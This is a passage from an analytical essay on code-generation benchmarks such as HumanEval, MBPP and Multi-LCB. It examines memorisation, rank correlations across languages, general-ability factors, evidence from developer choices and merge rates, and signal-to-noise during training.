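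Some of the lost points reflect poor prompt robustness rather than missing information. In one of the printed failures, the researchers deleted a sentence stating that a stack of cards never runs out. The sentence was redundant because the remaining text still specifies 100 cards labelled 0 and at most 100 steps, but the model started with an empty stack. In another, they deleted an example, and the model produced a longer palindrome even though the text still asks for the "shortest palindrome". The task hadn't changed in either case, so the model didn't need to ask a question to get it right.

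The scoring has a weakness too. If a model asks about something the annotators hadn't listed, it is told the point isn't ambiguous, even if the question was sensible. Fang and colleagues also did not test agents, which might resolve some doubts by reading a project's code or running its tests.

### Does a large drop mean memorisation?

A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers may recognise a problem by its wording, so rewording the problem could lower its score. Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the drop in scores in their experiment.

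But a large drop can have causes other than memorisation. A model that copies typos into its code would do the same on a new problem, and a vague prompt lowers scores whether or not the model has seen the original. InCoder's mistake with the garbled MBPP sentence could come from remembering the original wording, or from choosing between `==` and `!=` almost at random.

A small drop in score after rewording doesn't rule out memorisation. If a reworded version of HumanEval's first problem keeps the function name `has_close_elements` and the two examples, a model can still use them to reproduce a memorised solution, even if every sentence has changed.

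*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) shows how hard such results are to interpret. GPT-5.2 predicted the output of short programs with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 19.5% under perturbation. The smaller GPT-5 Nano lost only 0.2%, which makes memorisation a less obvious explanation for GPT-5.2's drop. GPT-5.2 also did far worse than Nano at predicting which error a program would raise (15% against 72%), and memorised answers wouldn't explain that gap. Something else, such as how much each model reasoned before answering, may have caused both gaps.

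A better test would reword both old problems and newly written ones of similar difficulty. If scores fell by 20 points on the old problems and by 5 on the new ones, memorisation could plausibly explain the 15-point difference. Researchers can get much more direct evidence of recall than a lower score by changing the task itself and checking whether the model still answers the original question, as Codex often did with the NumPy exercises altered for DS-1000.

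## Whether a narrow score predicts wider ability

HumanEval and MBPP may still be useful despite these gaps, because a test doesn't have to resemble the work it stands for as long as its scores rise and fall with performance on that work. A doctor can follow the course of an infection by taking the patient's temperature, although fever is only one part of the illness. If models that write better short functions also do better with libraries, other languages and large projects, anyone comparing two models can run HumanEval's 164 short problems and skip the more expensive tests.

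Whether this defence works depends on how people use the score. The evidence best supports using it to check whether a model is improving during training. It supports using the score to rank models only when they differ a lot, and it hardly supports using it to predict how often a model will succeed at wider work.

### Predicting the level

Suppose every model solved real tasks at exactly half the rate it solved HumanEval problems. The two sets of results would be perfectly correlated, yet each model's HumanEval score would be double its success rate on real tasks. So a correlation alone can't show that a score predicts the level of success.

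Halving the score would work in this example, but the defence needs a conversion that works for every model, and real results rule that out. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B almost matched GPT-4o on HumanEval but scored less than half as high on SwiftEval's Swift tasks, so any conversion that fits one of them is badly wrong for the other.

### Rank correlation in four models

Predicting a ranking is easier than predicting scores, since only the order has to carry over. The usual measure is Spearman's *rank correlation*, which compares each model's position in two lists. The table applies it to the models with the four best Python scores in Multi-LCB, which uses the same contest problems in twelve programming languages. The scores come from Ivanova and colleagues.

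| Model | Python | Rust | Python rank | Rust rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 47.7% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 70.5% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 63.1% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 2.8% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

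A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Here two of the six pairs of models swap order, because Qwen3 leads both GPT-OSS and DeepSeek in Python but trails both in Rust. Nemotron's sharp drop in Rust doesn't affect the result, because it was already last in Python.

### Evidence for the defence

Scores on several benchmarks that test wider skills correlate to some extent with HumanEval scores. Zhuo and colleagues reported a strong correlation between scores on BigCodeBench, their test of library use, and HumanEval+. *CoCo-Bench* (2025), which also covers understanding, modifying and reviewing code, found that its code-generation scores rose with HumanEval scores.

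More surprisingly, HumanEval scores also give some indication of how well models write tests for real projects, a very different task. In *TestGenEval* (2024), which measures this ability, HumanEval scores matched the results more closely than did scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or TestEval, another test-writing benchmark. Some models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were exceptions and did better on HumanEval than on the real projects. TestEval's weaker match was also partly due to a model that didn't follow its prompt.

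Researchers take a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for a *general factor*, a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. If it accounted for all of the variation, we could use one good benchmark to predict how a model ranks on every other.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single factor explained 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks, including HumanEval. Earlier results are less uniform. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation and another, of 29 models, that found three separate factors.

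Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. These correlations are high, but if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 still means that almost one pair of models in four changes order from one benchmark to the other.

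High correlations across categories also make it harder to say what a benchmark measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning and knowledge tests correlated with each other about as well as with tests of their own kind. One test of social bias correlated better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Similarly, HumanEval scores could correlate with scores on a test of library use mainly because both reflect general ability.

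Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Their comparison had no coding category, but HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench both ask for one Python function and run tests on it, so part of the correlation between their scores may come from the shared format.

### HumanEval against MBPP

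If one narrow test can stand in for wide ones, it should also be able to stand in for another narrow test. Cassano and colleagues made roughly this argument using their translated versions of HumanEval and MBPP. In 51 of their 57 combinations of model and programming language, the model scored higher on MBPP than on HumanEval. They concluded that HumanEval is probably more useful than MBPP, because it indicates performance equally well or better with fewer problems.

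The higher scores show only that MBPP was easier for the models of 2022. An easier test can still rank models correctly, and it may rank weak models better than a hard test does.

In Arimbur's results for seven models from 2024 and 2025, first-attempt scores on HumanEval and MBPP have a rank correlation of 0.71 by the formula above. The correlation rises to 0.89 after the models had a chance to repair their code. The repairs probably removed failures that had more to do with the prompt or with code extraction than with programming. Two tests of almost the same skill can therefore produce different rankings because of how someone runs them.

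### Rankings that change

The Multi-LCB results for all 24 models show how much the rank correlation between Python and Rust scores depends on which models it includes.

| Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.62 |
| All except the two Nemotron models | 0.85 |
| The five best of those 22 in Python | −0.10 |

Among the five strongest models, Python scores did not predict Rust scores at all, although someone who saw only the 0.85 would reasonably expect them to. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, and the result doesn't hold in every language. In C++, the same five models rank in the same order as in Python, except that the last two tie.

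HumanEval itself has produced reversals of this kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower than Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval and 41 points higher on SwiftEval.

On PolyCodeEval, which sets tasks of different sizes from the same projects, the better model or method also sometimes changed with the programming language. When Yang and colleagues had models write single functions without searching the project for related code, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in C++ (52.4% to 29.1%) but lost to it in Go (46.6% to 53.7%). AlignCoder, a method that retrieves related code, cut GPT-5.4's score in Python from 42.5% to 19.8% but raised it in JavaScript from 55.0% to 68.6%. A team that tested AlignCoder only in Python would have had reason to reject it, even though its retriever had been developed for Python and Java.

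Some of PolyCodeEval's reversals are less solid. Claude Code did slightly better than Codex on whole projects, with or without a skeleton, but each lead was only one project out of 58. Codex led by 20 points on single files, so the gap between them did change with task size. RepoCoder was the best way overall to supply GPT-5.4 with related code. A rival method, HCP, was best in Python, but only by about eight functions out of 252.

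Rankings can also be unreliable because developers train for the test. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) compared models' scores on HumanEval+ with their scores on its own easy problems. The models fell into two groups, one that scored similarly on both and one that did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on the new problems. The paper suggests that the second group may have been overfitted to HumanEval.

### Deep or contingent?

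Whether the correlations will last depends on why they exist. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want versatile models and developers work on every ability.

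Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one general ability drives them or developers improve separate skills together. A narrow score predicts wider ability in the first case, but in the second it stops doing so once a developer concentrates on one skill. Epoch AI found a little evidence for the second. Its general factor captured about half of the variation in scores, and a weaker second factor separated Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks, from models that were better at mathematics and vision. The Nemotron models are a more extreme case, since their strong Python results barely carried over to Rust.

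### Why the correlation fades at the top

Two things happen when a comparison includes only strong models. The first is that measurement error becomes large relative to the differences between them. Let V be the variance of the models' true scores (the square of their standard deviation) and E the variance of the error. Even if HumanEval skill and wider ability were perfectly correlated, the highest correlation anyone could expect to observe would be about

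√(V / (V + E)).

For a mixed group of weak and strong models, the true scores might have a standard deviation of 15 points and the error might be 3.5 points. The limit is then √(225/237), or 0.97. For a group of leading models near 95%, the true scores might differ by a standard deviation of only one point, with an error of 1.7 points. The limit drops to √(1/3.9), or 0.51. (The real limit is somewhat higher, because all the models answer the same problems and part of the error is common to all of them.)

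Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this if models also score near the maximum on them. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that pooling scores makes a comparison less dependent on any one test, but that comparing closely matched models still requires tests that separate the leading ones. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) likewise found that a small sample of questions ranked models in the same order as the full test more often when the models were further apart in performance.

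Even with perfect measurement, benchmark scores would correlate less among models of the same generation than across generations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so a group that contains both will show a high correlation between almost any two benchmarks. Within one generation, that shared improvement disappears, and differences in specialisation account for more of the variation. Epoch AI warns that the wide range of models in its own data pushes correlations up. The models tested on one of its benchmarks range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5.

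Krakauer tried to remove the effect by subtracting the release-date trend from each benchmark's scores. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so newer models' higher scores across benchmarks explain only part of the factor. Krakauer also analysed separate periods, using four benchmarks that again included HumanEval.

| Models released | Number of models | Share explained by one factor |
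|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The decline fits the argument, but the last row is weak evidence, because with only four models even random scores would produce a large first factor. The correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, is also weak evidence, because few models had scores on both and most of those were probably strong models near HumanEval's ceiling.

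### Developers' choices and finished work

All these comparisons are between benchmarks. A better test of the defence would compare benchmark scores with what happens when people use the models.

Chi and colleagues used developers' choices between suggestions in Copilot Arena to rank ten models. The ranking's correlation with those of three static benchmarks was 0.10 for LiveBench, −0.15 for LiveCodeBench and −0.10 for BigCodeBench. Its correlation with votes on coding questions in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models, was much higher, at 0.62. Smaller models tended to do better on the static tests than with developers.

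This result is weaker evidence against static tests than it appears, because ten models give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If two rankings of ten models were unrelated, their correlation would still typically be about 0.33 above or below zero. The ten models were also all fairly strong, which lowers correlations for the reasons above. Developers took a median of seven seconds to choose, so they were mostly judging whether a suggestion looked right.

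*BigCodeArena* (2025), which runs the models' code for the people who vote, found that its rankings had a correlation of 0.43 with BigCodeBench and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes. It also offers limited evidence that rankings agree better when the tasks are more alike. Its correlation with WebDev Arena, a site for comparing web apps, was 0.50 across all its tasks and 0.68 on its web tasks alone.

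The most direct evidence on finished work comes from a 19-day loss of access to Claude Fable 5. A US export-control directive cut off access on 12 June 2026, and most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval: −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2).

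The title claims more than the experiment can show. About 94% of the pull requests were already being merged before the upgrades, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have saved time or produced cleaner code without affecting whether its user merged the result. Still, if an 11-point gap on a test of real repairs is hard to detect in finished work, a two-point gap on HumanEval is a poor reason to choose a model.

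For ranking, the defence holds when one model is far ahead of another and neither developer has trained for the test, but most users in late 2026 are choosing among several models near the top, where it doesn't hold.

### Following one model through training

A developer who trains a model needs to know whether the latest version is better than the previous one. Many of the difficulties with rankings matter less here, because the developer is comparing versions of one model with the same prompt and grader. But the score has to change more when the model improves than it does by chance.

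*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark's *signal* by its *noise*. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores of models trained with similar amounts of computing power, divided by their mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the mean. If similar models score between 20% and 32%, and one model's scores have a standard deviation of two points around the same mean, the signal-to-noise ratio is 12/2, or 6.

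The table shows the ratios for four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Size of model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 3.64 | 0.88 |
| 7 billion parameters | 6.25 | 5.09 |
| 13 billion | 5.18 | 4.52 |
| 32 billion | 3.19 | 3.57 |

At the smallest model size, MBPP was practically useless for comparing models, because random fluctuation in its scores was larger than the gap between the best and worst models. HumanEval had a higher ratio of gap to fluctuation at three of the four sizes, which supports Cassano and colleagues' preference for HumanEval better than the fact that MBPP was easier.

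A high ratio also helps developers, who often compare training data on small models before paying to train a large one. Heineman and colleagues found that benchmarks with a higher ratio were more likely to rank the data in the same order at both sizes. The ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the small models predicted the large models' ranking correctly. They tested mainly question-answering benchmarks, and always used small-model results on a benchmark to predict large-model results on that same benchmark. The result shows that a steady score reliably measures progress on that benchmark, but not that it tracks wider ability.

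Choosing benchmarks for their low noise can narrow the range of skills a developer tracks. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes predicting a program's input or output as a relevant and unique skill, but it leaves CruxEval, which tests that skill, out of its average score because the benchmark was too noisy.

Based on the general-factor studies, a base model whose HumanEval score climbs from 10% to 40% is probably getting better at other programming too. This is much less certain later in training. For example, Zhang and colleagues' library training more than doubled a model's score on one library without raising its HumanEval score. HumanEval is therefore a reasonable measure of progress while a model is learning to program in general, but not once its developer starts teaching it something HumanEval doesn't test.
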